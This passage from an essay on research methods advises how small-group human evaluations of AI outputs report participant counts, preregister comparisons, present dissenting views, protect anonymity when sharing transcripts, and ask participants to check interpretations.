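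Changing "nurses" to "participants" can still leave it unclear how many people held a view. In a group of twelve, "participants felt that the tool was unsafe" could mean all twelve or the two who talked most. A count fixes this if everyone answered the question. If the point only came up in conversation, "at least four people raised this" is more accurate than "four of the twelve thought so".

### Preregistering a comparison

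Preregistration means publishing a plan before collecting the data. According to *Preregistering NLP Research (2021)*, researchers can fill in most of the Human Evaluation Datasheet before a study begins. For a comparison between groups, the plan should name the groups, the outputs, the question and the expected direction of the difference. It should also state whether the comparison uses ratings from before or after the discussion, and how the analysis will account for participants being in the same group.

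The main benefit of preregistration is that readers know how many comparisons the researchers planned. In a study where 57 employees evaluated rewritten answers, the gap on fairness between native and non-native speakers would have been much more convincing if the team had preregistered only that comparison.

Some qualitative researchers object to preregistration because the point of a discussion is to hear things nobody planned for. A moderator with a registered list of questions might cut off the most important remark, and an analyst who develops codes while reading can't list them in advance. These are good reasons not to register the whole study, but the team can still register the one or two numerical comparisons it cares about and label everything else exploratory.

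Registration also can't fix a bad design, such as STELA's comparison of rule counts. Readers need to check what a team actually registered. In the *JUDGEBERT* datasheet, the answer to the first question is "For preregistration", but the answer is "No" to a later question about whether the researchers had preregistered the design.

### Reporting people who disagreed

COREQ has an item for unusual cases and minor themes. These help readers see the limits of a finding. If eleven people in a study find a chatbot's tone rude and one finds it refreshingly direct, a developer learns that softening the tone may make the chatbot less appealing to some users.

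One objection to quoting dissenters is that a single vivid dissenter can get as much space as eleven people on the other side, which falsely suggests an even split. Stating the numbers beside the quotation mostly prevents this. Another objection is that researchers may add a token disagreement to look thorough. It is more useful to explain how the dissenting case affects the main interpretation. For example, if only one participant liked the tone, the report can say whether that person had seen the same answers as the others.

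COREQ suggests identifying the speaker of each quotation, for example by participant number. Readers can then tell whether three complaints came from three people or from one, as with the remarks about pictures of Pakistan. But numbers also let readers collect everything one person said, which may be enough to identify them in a small community.

### Sharing transcripts

With full transcripts, other researchers could recode the discussions, look for dissent the team missed and check whether a quotation means the same in context. But the usual advice to publish all data is hard to follow in qualitative and mixed-methods work. In *Three steps to open science for qualitative research in psychology*, Branney (2023) looks for open science practices that suit such work.

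Removing names from a transcript often won't protect participants. Only two AmaXhosa participants scored the AI-made stories, and anyone who knew one of them could probably recognise both. The comedians were also at risk, since being known to use AI could damage their careers. Participants may also say less if they expect the transcript to be made public, which could make the data worse.

Participants in a group discussion share a transcript. If five people agree to publication and the sixth refuses, deleting the sixth person's remarks may leave the others replying to something readers can't see. The team therefore has to decide how to handle a refusal before recruiting, and should not pressure anyone to agree.

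I think most teams running small-group evaluations should publish the outputs, the moderator's questions, the codebook and as much of the ratings data as anonymity allows, but not the full transcripts. An independent researcher could read the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement and check a few of the main claims. This gives outsiders less than open data would, but it addresses the most serious worry, that nobody outside the team has compared the conclusions with the conversation.

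### Asking participants about the interpretation

COREQ has separate items for returning transcripts to participants and for asking them about the findings. Returning transcripts lets participants correct errors, such as a misheard festival name. After a group discussion, it may be better to send people only their own remarks.

Participants who comment on the findings can expose a misreading. Suppose an analyst concludes that Pakistani participants wanted modern scenes, and two of them reply that they wanted traditional ones too. Without their correction, the developer would have replaced one stereotype with another. This check matters most when the researchers come from outside the community.

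Braun and Clarke argue that not every study must pass member checking, in which researchers ask participants to review the findings. An analyst may notice a pattern across eight groups that no single participant could have seen, and a participant's disagreement wouldn't make it wrong. Participants may also approve a summary out of politeness, change their minds after the discussion or not reply at all. If only three of twenty participants reply, the team shouldn't write that "participants confirmed the findings".

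Participants can best judge what they meant, but their agreement with an explanation doesn't confirm what caused their scores. When a participant rejects an interpretation that the researchers still believe, the researchers can print both the interpretation and the objection, and let readers check them against the quotations.
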